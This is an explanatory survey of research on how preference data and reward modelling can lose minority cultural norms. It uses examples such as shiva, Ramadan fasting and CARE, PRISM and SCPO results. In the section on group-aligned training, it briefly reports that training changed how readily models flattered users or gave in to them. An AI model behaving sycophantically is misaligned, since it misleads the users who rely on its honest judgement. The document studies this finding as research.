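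### How well identity predicts judgements

Some evidence suggests that recruiting annotators by identity has less effect on the topics they raise than one might expect. Kirk and colleagues tested whether gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion predicted which of 22 topics people raised in PRISM. About 1% of the estimated effects would be statistically significant by chance at the threshold they used, and 11% were. Identity therefore had some influence, but most combinations of group and topic showed no clear effect. The researchers also clustered opening messages by meaning. In 84% of the clusters, the participants were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw. One cluster, on whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

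*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) covers people's judgements rather than what they ask. It reports on about 23,000 annotations, in which ten people per scenario chose the better of two actions. People in every demographic group the researchers recorded chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates.

Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to simulate panels of 100 people, with each panel choosing one model for everyone, and the results show how an average can conceal a difference between groups. All-white panels appeared to choose models that suited the overall population slightly better than those chosen by representative panels, but non-white participants were worse off with the all-white panels' choices.

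Averages are especially likely to hide disagreement about rare norms. Suppose a researcher measures how often Muslims and non-Muslims agree with a general-purpose reward model. On 499 of every 500 comparisons, the two groups agree with it equally often. On the remaining one, which is about the Ramadan fast, 70% of non-Muslims but only 5% of Muslims agree with it. Over all comparisons, the groups' agreement rates differ by 65/500, or 0.13 percentage points. With 31 Muslims judging 20 comparisons each, the standard error for their group would be about 2 percentage points, so the study would not detect the difference.

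Groups can therefore have similar averages and still differ greatly over a rare norm. Similar averages suggest that additional members of a group would choose much as everyone else does on most questions, so recruiting them is unlikely to fill a coverage gap by itself.

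## Which questions and answers annotators see

Even a panel of annotators that exactly mirrored the world's population could judge only the questions and answers the developer showed it. In the earlier calculation, a quota of 50 community members given targeted questions was expected to produce 500 judgements on their norm. Those judgements help only when the answers being compared differ on the norm. If the answers differ in this way for one question in seven, about 71 of the 500 judgements are useful.

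### Questions that locals never ask

People who follow a custom rarely need to ask about it, so questions about customs are scarce in the material developers collect. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues measured this scarcity while building a preference dataset of the same name, which covers Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. They started with Aya, a large multilingual collection of human-written questions and answers, and kept those about a particular culture. That left 1,324 of 4,909 Chinese questions, 600 of 3,264 Japanese ones and 457 of 14,210 Arabic ones. Four English-language collections of cultural facts added 50 to 61 questions per culture.

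They then sorted the questions by type. "Social norms" covers how people behave towards each other, and "everyday commonsense" covers daily facts that locals take for granted. For the three cultures together, the counts are:

| Source of the questions | Social norms | Everyday commonsense | Named things, opinions, language and proverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two general question-and-answer collections | 26 | 14 | 1,387 |
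| Four collections of cultural facts | 86 | 49 | 36 |
| New questions from native speakers | 213 | 241 | 193 |

Fewer than 3% of the cultural questions in the general collections were about norms or commonsense. By this count, the finished dataset has 3.6 times as many questions of these two types as the six earlier collections supplied, much lower than the paper's overall figure of 16.6 times.

Native speakers who had lived abroad searched social media for phrases such as "culture shock" to find new questions. This works because newcomers notice what locals take for granted. It probably works less well for norms that differ between neighbouring groups, such as two branches of one religion, because posts about moving abroad seldom mention those differences.

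Guo and colleagues also checked how much of this knowledge is on the web. Native speakers said they could answer 87 to 100% of the norm and commonsense questions without looking anything up. Yet when GPT-4o graded the first ten Google results for each of these questions, the best result averaged only 2.3 to 3.0 out of 10. The pattern was reversed for questions about Arabic language and proverbs, where locals knew 20% of the answers and the best search result averaged 7.2. For norms and commonsense, English searches sometimes scored higher than native-language ones. One such question was whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do.

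The team deliberately left out contested subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab, a face veil, are justified. This made it easier for annotators to agree, but left the dataset with little on norms that divide a community.

### What training on the new questions changed

Nine language models answered each question, and native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10. Guo and colleagues paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one and used the pairs to train four smaller models with DPO. GPT-4o then marked the models on 150 new questions per culture by comparing their answers with ones people had written. Its marks correlated closely with native speakers' ratings, at 0.93. The average marks before and after training were:

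| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

On social norms alone, all four models improved in all three cultures, by 0.03 to 0.83 points. Each result is based on only 30 questions, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

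The cultural pairs usually helped more than larger sets of general-purpose pairs. For Llama in Chinese, they brought the average to 4.89, compared with 4.16 for the better general set. In Arabic, Llama did equally well with either kind of data.

The researchers conclude that preference training works only if a model already has some cultural knowledge. Their Chinese results support this only weakly, because Llama and Mistral started at similar levels and Llama gained far more. The Japanese results are stronger evidence. Before any training on cultural preferences, a version of Mistral with extra training on Japanese text scored 3.41, compared with 2.34 for the original Mistral. The preference data then raised its score by 0.40 points, but raised the original's by only 0.01.

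### A preference that no choice can reveal

A well-chosen question doesn't help if the answers are too alike. The grieving user described earlier is an example from Zhang and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset at Meta. In that example, some people would want a religious reply and others a secular one.

Suppose the model writes only secular replies. Reply S1 says that healing takes time, and reply S2 suggests a support group. The model never writes a religious reply, F, which believers would rank first and non-believers would rank last. Both groups would prefer S1 to S2, so annotators who see only those two replies would all pick S1, and the data would not show their disagreement about F.

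The two groups want opposite things from F, but their recorded choices are identical. Any method that trains only on those choices must therefore produce the same model for both groups, no matter how many people take part.

The Bradley-Terry loss for this comparison depends only on the difference r_S1 − r_S2, so the loss is the same whether r_F, the reward for F, is 10 or −10. The trained reward model can still score F, but that score depends on the underlying language model and on comparisons from other questions.

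Annotators wouldn't have to compare F with S1 directly. If they compared F with a third reply, T, and T with S1, the two differences would add up:

r_F − r_S1 = (r_F − r_T) + (r_T − r_S1)

But at least one comparison would have to include F, or a reply enough like it for the reward model to generalise.

Annotators' written comments are another possible source of information. Community Alignment includes explanations for 44% of its comparisons, and a believer could use one to say that she had hoped for a prayer. Standard training on preference pairs does not use these comments.

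The choice of questions can also exclude a topic such as grief before any answers exist. Zhang and colleagues had a model write the prepared questions for Community Alignment. They suggested religion and family as subjects but told it to avoid mental and emotional health, so a question about grief could enter the dataset only if an annotator raised it.

### How alike the models' answers are

To find out how often answers lack variety, Zhang and colleagues described the values the answers express using two dimensions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived these dimensions from the World Values Survey, which asks people about topics such as the importance of God in their lives and their national pride.

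One dimension runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which prioritise tolerance, equality and a say in public decisions. The researchers chose these dimensions because they are so broad that a dataset meant to capture diverse preferences should at least cover them.

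The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday questions, with four answers to each. Two answers represented opposite ends of a value dimension, a third balanced them, and the fourth was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. About 70% of the questions used the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and the rest used individualism or gender roles.

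A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. Scores varied widely within every country but differed little between countries, although the same dimensions separate countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues think the countries looked similar because the questions were everyday and non-political.

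The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same questions freely, and used GPT-4o to judge which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers call this sameness across models from different companies an algorithmic monoculture. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

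The English answers matched the preference scores of only 41% of people. The researchers counted a person as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more concerned with security than every model, or both.

That doesn't mean 59% of people disliked the usual answers, because the calculation leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer. People picked that answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. The researchers excluded these choices because Llama's answer usually leaned the same way as one of the other three, which would have tilted the scores. When they included them, people's scores moved towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational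 values.

GPT-4o's judgements are also imperfect. They matched the researchers' own labels 80 to 84% of the time for traditional and secular-rational values, and 88 to 91% of the time for survival and self-expression values.

The study contains little about particular customs. For a question asking for productivity tips, the secular-rational answer describes psychological effects, while the traditional one recommends discipline and the example of earlier generations. A dataset could contain thousands of traditional answers like this without covering customs such as what to bring to a house of mourning.

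### Asking for four different answers

Developers usually get candidate answers by putting the same question to a model several times, with a setting called temperature controlling how random its word choices are. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across the models they tested, only 15% of sets of four answers included a traditional one, and 30% included one expressing survival values.

If every answer had the same independent chance q of being traditional, the chance of at least one in a set of four would be

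1 − (1 − q)^4

This equals 0.15 when q is about 0.04. At that rate, a developer would need 23 answers per question to have a 60% chance of getting a traditional one. Because q varies between questions, 23 answers might not be enough for some of them.

Changing the temperature didn't reliably vary the values expressed in the answers, since different words can express the same values. GPT-4o began all four of its ordinary answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" with "Of course!"

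The researchers instead asked the model for all four answers in one request and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values". The second answer can then depend on the first. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. With this method, GPT-4o sometimes encouraged the procrastinating user to spend five minutes on the task instead.

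The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value. In the other 40% of sets, annotators who wanted a traditional answer would still have had none to choose.

### Training on PRISM's questions

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether more varied answers make preferences easier to learn. They took the opening questions from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers. The first had four ordinary answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had four diverse answers that Llama wrote in response to a single request.

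GPT-4o stood in for the annotators. For each value in turn, it chose whichever answer expressed that value most strongly. The researchers trained two Llama models on its choices by four methods, then had GPT-4o compare the new answers with those of the untrained models on 608 other questions. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference. For the smaller model and traditional values, the win rates were:

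| Training method | Ordinary answers, one model | Original answers, 21 models | Diverse answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 49.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 49.5% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
| DPO | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |

With ordinary answers, even a perfectly consistent preference for tradition had almost no effect. Answers from 21 models helped slightly. Diverse answers from a single model helped much more, giving the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was survival values when the smaller model had ten examples in its prompt.

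On PRISM's questions, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time about traditional and secular-rational values but only 78% of the time about survival and self-expression values, which is lower than in the main study. The lower accuracy matters less here because GPT-4o both made the choices and marked the results. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn GPT-4o's preferences, including its mistakes, not whether religious people would like the resulting answers.

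For PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues deliberately paired an answer that fit a survey respondent's views with one that conflicted with them. These answers preserved much of the difference between countries found in the survey. A simple classifier using them identified which of five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time, compared with 89% using the original survey responses and 20% by guessing.

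### When the model doesn't know the norm

Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned about diverse values but don't express them by default. That is plausible for broad values like tradition and security, but less certain for a specific custom. If a model hasn't learned that visitors bring food to a shiva, it might respond to a request for diverse answers with four that all recommend sending flowers, each for a different reason.

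Models sometimes have cultural knowledge but fail to use it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether models use the measurement units customary where a user comes from. The models could infer the user's background and recall the right units, but often didn't use them unless prompted to take these steps in order. *TALES* (2025) similarly describes stories that misrepresent Indian cultures even though the models have the relevant knowledge. Better prompts could bring out norms that models have learned but don't apply.

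Other norms may be missing altogether. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four leading models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find everyday behaviour. They compared the estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people, who had judged 15 behaviours in 10 situations each. On average, the models estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. The correlation between their estimates and the real pattern averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be perfect.

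The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about behaviour they consider vulgar. This explanation fits the CARE preference dataset study, in which searches for everyday commonsense returned poor results.

Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. None of the four models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia when prompted in either English or Arabic. These results can't show whether the models lack the information or the prompts failed to bring it out.

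*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture* (2026) points more towards missing knowledge. The Igbo are a people of south-eastern Nigeria. For six of the eight models tested, the accuracy and richness of cultural content didn't differ significantly between English and Igbo questions, and the paper concludes that the knowledge gap already exists in English. One of the six, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the candidate answers for Community Alignment.

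Asking a model for diverse answers may also produce false descriptions of customs. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, notes that models told to speak for a group sometimes repeat outsiders' stereotypes of it. An annotator who knows the norm can reject such an answer only if the other answers shown include a better one.

A developer can avoid this limit by letting annotators write their own answers. Zhang and colleagues did so in a pilot study with about 200 people per country, who could describe the reply they wanted if none of the answers suited them. An annotator who knows the customs of shiva could then suggest bringing a meal, and the developer could pair her answer with one of the model's.

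## How merging judgements loses minority norms

An annotator who adds the missing answer about bringing a meal can't decide how the reward model scores it, because other annotators judge it too. Suppose 95% of annotators are outsiders to a community, and 80% of them prefer answer A to answer B. The remaining 5% hold the norm that decides the comparison, and all of them prefer B. Answer A then wins 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward difference reproduces that percentage:

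r_A − r_B = ln(0.76 / 0.24) ≈ 1.15

Without the community, A would win 80% of comparisons, and the difference in reward would be ln(0.80 / 0.20), or about 1.39. The community's unanimous judgement reduces this difference by about 0.23, but A still scores higher, and later training can amplify the remaining difference. A and B would score equally if the community made up 37.5% of the annotators.

Strength of feeling has no effect on this result. An outsider who slightly prefers lilies counts as much as a mourner who would be upset to receive them. If the 5% cared a hundred times as much as everyone else, the difference would still be 1.15.

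The same 76% could come from a population with no communities, in which each person picks A about three times in four. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard methods assume something like this and treat conflicting choices as noise around a shared truth. That may be roughly right for judgements of clarity or grammar, but people who choose B because of a norm they hold would choose it again for the same reason.

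### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's community or the instructions she followed. They proved that Bradley-Terry training on pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score.

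With two answers, the Borda count agrees with a majority vote. With three, it may not. Suppose that 60% of annotators know about shiva and rank the meal first, while the other 40% find uninvited food intrusive and rank it last. The other two answers are a general one, which offers condolences and asks what would help, and one that suggests a card. Of all the annotators, 90% prefer the general answer to the card. The percentages come from an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, applied here to the mourning case:

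| Answer | Preferred to the meal | Preferred to the general answer | Preferred to the card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| General answer | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| Card | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

Most people prefer the meal to each of the other two answers, yet the general answer gets the highest reward. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the general answer's fitted reward is about 0.15 higher than the meal's. The reward model then predicts that 46% of people prefer the meal to the general answer, but 60% actually do. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that a type of model that fits every individual's choices may not fit the choices of the whole population.

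*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to pick the head-to-head winner as a known fault of Borda voting. So a norm can lose even when most annotators hold it, if a blander answer offends fewer people.

The outcome also depends on how often the language model writes each answer. If it writes the general answer three times in slightly different words, and annotators split evenly between the versions, each version's average falls to 57.5%. The meal then wins, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

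Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives near-duplicates less weight. It requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and its guarantee assumes that preferences don't change too sharply between similar answers. That assumption may not hold for norms. "Drink plenty of water before dawn" and "drink plenty of water before training" are almost the same sentence, but only the first is acceptable for the fasting footballer.

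The same survey describes a proof that a simple reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on the right order. The model uses the same weights to score all answers, so fitting the more common kinds of comparison can make it get a rarer kind wrong. The proof doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### What the choices leave out

No voting rule can recover strength of feeling from anonymous choices between two answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two imaginary populations, each split evenly over whether answer B is better than answer A, so the recorded choices are 50-50 in both. In the first, B's supporters would gain 3 points from it and its opponents would lose 1, so choosing B helps on average. In the second, the supporters would gain 1 and the opponents would lose 3, so choosing B does harm on average.

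Slightly richer records would help identify hidden types of annotator. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that this requires rankings of three or more answers. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons from the same person are enough, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several answers at a time, so OpenAI's records contained this kind of information, but the Bradley-Terry loss did not use the links between one person's choices.

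*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average benefit a training method can lose in the worst case by fitting one reward to people whose preferences differ. When people choose reliably, the worst case for standard training is at least about twice as bad as the best that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. Adding a KL penalty can make the worst case for standard training far worse.

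An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best guarantee. It looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy, rather than relying on a single score. In the example with three answers, it would choose the meal. But it would not help the 5% community, because A beats B head-to-head and Nash learning without a KL penalty would choose A every time.

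### Keeping more than one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a spread of possible scores. A wide spread suggests that annotators disagree for a reason the data doesn't record. They tested this on Anthropic's data, where some choices reflected helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling the two kinds for the model. An ordinary reward model scored the unsafe answer higher in 25% of 187 pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer. Scoring answers by the low end of their spread reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

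Such caution works well when one side has a good reason to object. When people dispute a norm, they disagree about both the lilies and the meal, so both would have wide spreads. A cautious developer might end up with a vague answer that is unobjectionable but useless.

Another option is to use a set of reward functions that reproduces how annotators split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes that if 76% of people prefer A, reward functions with 76% of the total weight should score A higher. The method needs no group labels, which is useful because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. A small set of reward functions can match the population closely on average.

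Average error is a weak test for a rare norm, though. Suppose the set doesn't account for the 5% community and predicts 80% instead of 76%. The squared error on that comparison is 0.0016. If one comparison in 500 involves the norm, the mistake adds only 0.0000032 to the average error.

The developer must also decide how to use the set of reward functions. Picking one at random for each request would preserve the variety of answers across many users, but a user asking about shiva would get answer A about three times in four.

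### A separate score for each group

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained separate versions of four language models for 13 groups of Americans defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. For each survey question, they treated the group's most common answer as chosen and any other answer as rejected.

With DPO, every group's models matched its views more often. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the match rate rose from 29% to 41%. The gains varied by group even though each had the same amount of training data. The match rate for Democrats started higher than the rate for Republicans and rose more, so the gap roughly doubled. The training also changed how readily the models flattered users or gave in to them, in ways that varied by group.

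Zhao and colleagues used a survey question for a group only if more than 30 of its members had answered it. Many religious and Indigenous communities would have too few respondents in a national survey to meet that threshold. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a design that needs less data per person. It models each annotator's score as a weighted mix of a few shared reward components, so it cannot capture a custom that none of those components reflects.

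Group scores also require choosing which group's score to use. The person asking what to send to a house of mourning is a colleague, who may not be Jewish. Using the score for the colleague's own group could lead a model to recommend lilies. The relevant community is the one receiving the gift, and the mention of shiva in the question shows that this community is Jewish.

### Putting the worst-off group first

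In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train one policy using a separate reward model for each group of annotators. To form the groups, they assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, then retrain each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it. They repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of reinforcement learning, they find the group with the lowest expected reward and adjust the policy to raise that group's reward.

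In one experiment, researchers trained a single reward model on the preferences of two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 70% of the first group's choices and 67% of the second's. When the second group was ten times as large as the first, accuracy rose to 72% for the second group but fell to 42% for the first, which is worse than guessing.

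In one comparison, the MaxMin policy's answers beat the starting model's 60% of the time by the smaller group's standards. A policy trained with a single reward did so 45% of the time when its data was split ten to one, and 52% when the split was even. The test had only 50 prompts. The group-sorting experiment used evenly split groups, so it doesn't show that the method can find a small minority in lopsided data.

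A deeper difficulty is deciding which group is worst off. Adding ten to all of one group's rewards would not change its predicted choices, but it could change which group has the lowest reward. Developers need a rule for putting the groups' rewards on a common scale, and they can't derive that rule from the recorded choices.

Focusing only on the worst-off group can also greatly reduce the benefit to everyone else. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a compromise to choose which judgements to collect on a fixed budget. Developers can adjust its formula gradually from favouring the average benefit towards favouring the benefit of the worst-off group, and can give chosen groups extra weight. The paper shows that maximising the average can leave a group's needs unmet even when the budget could have met everyone's.

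### Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization

Oh and colleagues developed Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), which adapts a general-purpose reward model to one country at a time. It keeps only the annotators' choices to which the general model gave a probability below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, these are the choices that conflict with the general model. SCPO then gives each remaining pair a weight:

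weight = min(1, e^((r_chosen − r_rejected)/β))

Both rewards come from the general model, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. SCPO then trains the model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, multiplied by these weights.

SCPO gives less weight to each choice based on a custom when that custom contradicts the general model more strongly. Suppose the general model scores the lilies 1.4 and the meal 0.6, and an annotator chooses the meal. The general model gave that choice a probability of 0.31, so SCPO keeps the pair. With β = 1, the pair's weight is e^−0.8, or 0.45. If the general model had scored the lilies 3 points above the meal, the weight would be 0.05.

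Oh and colleagues trained on PRISM participants' choices in Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They held back 15% of the participants for testing. The table gives the average percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked as the annotators did, for two starting models, OpenAssistant and the newer and larger Tülu 3:

| Training | OpenAssistant, all test pairs | OpenAssistant, pairs that conflict with the general model | Tülu 3, all test pairs |
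|---|---|---|---|
| None (the general model) | 58.6 | 0, by definition | 62.6 |
| All of the country's choices | 62.1 | 27.4 | 62.9 |
| Conflicting choices only, unweighted | 46.9 | 63.0 | 39.1 |
| All choices, weighted | 61.1 | 18.2 | 63.0 |
| SCPO | 62.7 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
| SCPO with tuned settings | 63.4 | 28.7 | 61.8 |

With OpenAssistant, tuned SCPO did 1.3 points better than ordinary training on all the choices. The two were almost equal on the conflicting pairs, where tuned SCPO still ranked more than 70% against the annotators' choices. With Tülu 3, both versions of SCPO did worse than the unmodified general model.

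Selecting the pairs did help with OpenAssistant. Accuracy averaged 63.7% with SCPO's selection, compared with 60.3% when Oh and colleagues kept the same number of pairs at random. On a separate survey-based test, SCPO's scores resembled national opinion more closely than the general model's, averaging 89.7 out of 100 against 83.0. Those averages cover four countries, chosen because SCPO had already done well there on PRISM.

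Oh and colleagues call the conflicting pairs "true country-specific" preferences, but they caution that this is only a working definition. A different general model would produce a different set, and showing that the pairs reflect real cultural values would require ethnographic research. In the examples they examined, the responses in highly weighted pairs often differed in tone, style or depth of explanation. A reward model could learn such preferences without learning any custom.

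### Should a norm count for more than its share of votes?

Putting the worst-off group first can give a 5% community far more than 5% of the influence, which needs a justification. There is a good one in the mourning case, because most outsiders who choose the lilies don't know the custom. They have no rival view about shiva and would probably change their minds if someone told them. The family also has to live with the result, while the outsiders lose nothing if the meal wins.

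The argument is weaker when annotators all understand the question and still disagree. Suppose a parent asks whether a sixteen-year-old should be allowed to date. Religious and secular annotators may give different answers without either group missing a fact. There is no obvious reason to give a small community's view extra weight in the advice given to every parent, though it might deserve more weight if the parent belongs to that community and asks for advice consistent with its teaching.

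Some researchers want a common standard that no group can override. *Position* (2026) accepts that ordinary preference training averages away contested judgements, but argues for putting a "non-negotiable objective floor" first, even though that floor would rule out many preferences people have. One set of rules is also easier for outsiders to inspect than hundreds, and Halpern and colleagues' 2026 survey warns that tailoring answers to each user could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

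Whoever writes a common standard has their own norms. A weighted average of humanity's moral views has the same problem, because somebody must choose the weights. Many questions about norms also have no universal answer. Opening a gift immediately may be polite in one workplace and awkward in another, so a single rule would lead to bad advice for some users.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A minimum standard that forbids serious harm doesn't cover lilies or gifts, so local norms can still apply to them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* distinguishes three aims for questions people disagree on: presenting the range of reasonable views, following a specified group's view, or matching the proportions of views in a population. The second aim suits the footballer's question because he has said that he is fasting. The first may better suit the parent who asks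 about dating without mentioning a religion.

### Dissenters within a community

Giving a community its own score can harm members who disagree with its majority. Suppose 60% of a community accepts a rule, while the other 40% and most outsiders reject it. A single score pooled across everyone would favour the dissenters' view. But if the community has its own score, trained as Zhao and colleagues trained theirs, the chosen answer is always the one the 60% prefer.

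A seventeen-year-old from an observant Muslim family who has stopped believing might ask an assistant how to handle Ramadan at home. Observant annotators might prefer an answer that encourages her to fast, but she may need help talking to her parents or advice on keeping her doubts private for now. If the assistant relies on those annotators' scores because of her Muslim background, it could push her toward the norm she is questioning.

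Dividing the community into smaller groups helps only while each group has enough data. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* describes another option, presenting the range of views within a group. For example, an answer about the start of Ramadan could explain the different ways of determining the date. This makes answers longer and can make a view that few members hold look as common as the main one.

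### Norms that harm people

Some norms harm people who never accepted them. For example, a landlord might ask for help wording an advertisement so that people from a lower caste won't apply. Annotators who share his norm may prefer an answer that helps him, even though it harms the people he excludes. A method that prioritises the worst-off group would protect those people only if they were one of the groups it used.

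Several technical safeguards use distance from majority opinion as a proxy for harm. Oh and colleagues intend SCPO's weights to dampen extreme preferences. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that developers can remove the reward functions that disagree most with the population without losing much accuracy. Such safeguards may suppress a harmless mourning custom because it is far from majority opinion, and they would miss a prejudice that most annotators share.

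Giving more weight to strong feelings risks catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. It would also encourage annotators to exaggerate.

Knowing a norm well can prevent harm to the people who follow it. If a man who takes insulin asks how to fast for Ramadan, an answer that just urges him to fast would be dangerous. It would also misstate the norm, because Islamic teaching exempts people if fasting would endanger their health. An annotator who knows the norm well would reject the answer for both reasons.

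Other cases remain hard even when everyone understands the norm. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions for religious reasons. If an adult Witness asks about surgery, an assistant can respect his refusal and explain the alternatives he can discuss with his doctors. But if he asks how to prevent a transfusion that his young daughter needs to survive, the assistant should give more weight to a common standard that protects her life, because she bears the risk and is too young to have accepted the rule.

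## How a reward model scores norms it was not taught

No method of merging judgements can help with a norm that nobody judged. The reward model still scores every answer about shiva, the Jewish mourning period, even if none of its training comparisons required a judgement about a mourning custom. That score depends on the underlying language model and on comparisons about other subjects.

### Where the number comes from

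In a scalar reward model, the language model converts the question and answer into a long list of numbers, called features. A small layer on top multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. Training on preference data sets the weights and also adjusts the features, which come mainly from the language model's earlier training on text.

Suppose a reward model had only three features, each with a clear meaning:

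| Feature | Lilies answer | Meal answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm wording | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Specific detail | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Fits the mourners' customs | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The lilies answer scores 2.3 and the meal answer 1.9, so the model predicts that an annotator would pick the lilies 60% of the time. The underlying language model represents the fact that the meal fits the custom, but this doesn't affect the score because the third weight is still at its starting value, which is zero in this example. Training didn't change that weight because no comparison had answers that differed in whether they fit the custom.

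Suppose that comparisons about greetings and wedding gifts had raised the third weight to 0.5. The meal would score 2.4 and win, although nobody had judged a question about shiva. A reward model can score a norm correctly without being taught it, but only if its features capture the norm and other comparisons have given those features some weight. Real reward models have thousands of features, few of them this easy to interpret, so researchers have to infer from the scores whether both conditions hold.

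### What the language model underneath contributes

Christian and colleagues used exhaustive token search to find differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that had been trained identically. They asked a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. Because the researchers don't have to choose candidate answers, they can't miss a high-scoring one they didn't think of.

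Christian and colleagues did this for ten leading open reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists had classified as about "agency", such as "success", or "communion", such as "friends". The Llama-based models ranked agency words relatively higher as the best thing and communion words relatively higher as the worst. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens for the best thing, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

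A second word list covered moral concepts. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about care, loyalty and sanctity, and the Llama-based models to words about authority and fairness. The sanctity result looks relevant to religious norms, but it is hard to interpret because the Gemma-based models also ranked sanctity words higher when the prompt asked for the worst thing. They may score such words highly whatever the question.

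The differences exist before any reward training. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that ordinary Llama and Gemma models give to these words, before and after the models learn to follow instructions. They also used the idea behind DPO, which treats the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities as a reward. If one model gives a word a probability of 0.3 and the other gives it 0.1, the reward is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

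This measure exaggerates differences over words that neither model is likely to use. A word with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion would score 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each score by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.22 for the first word and almost nothing for the second. By this measure, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

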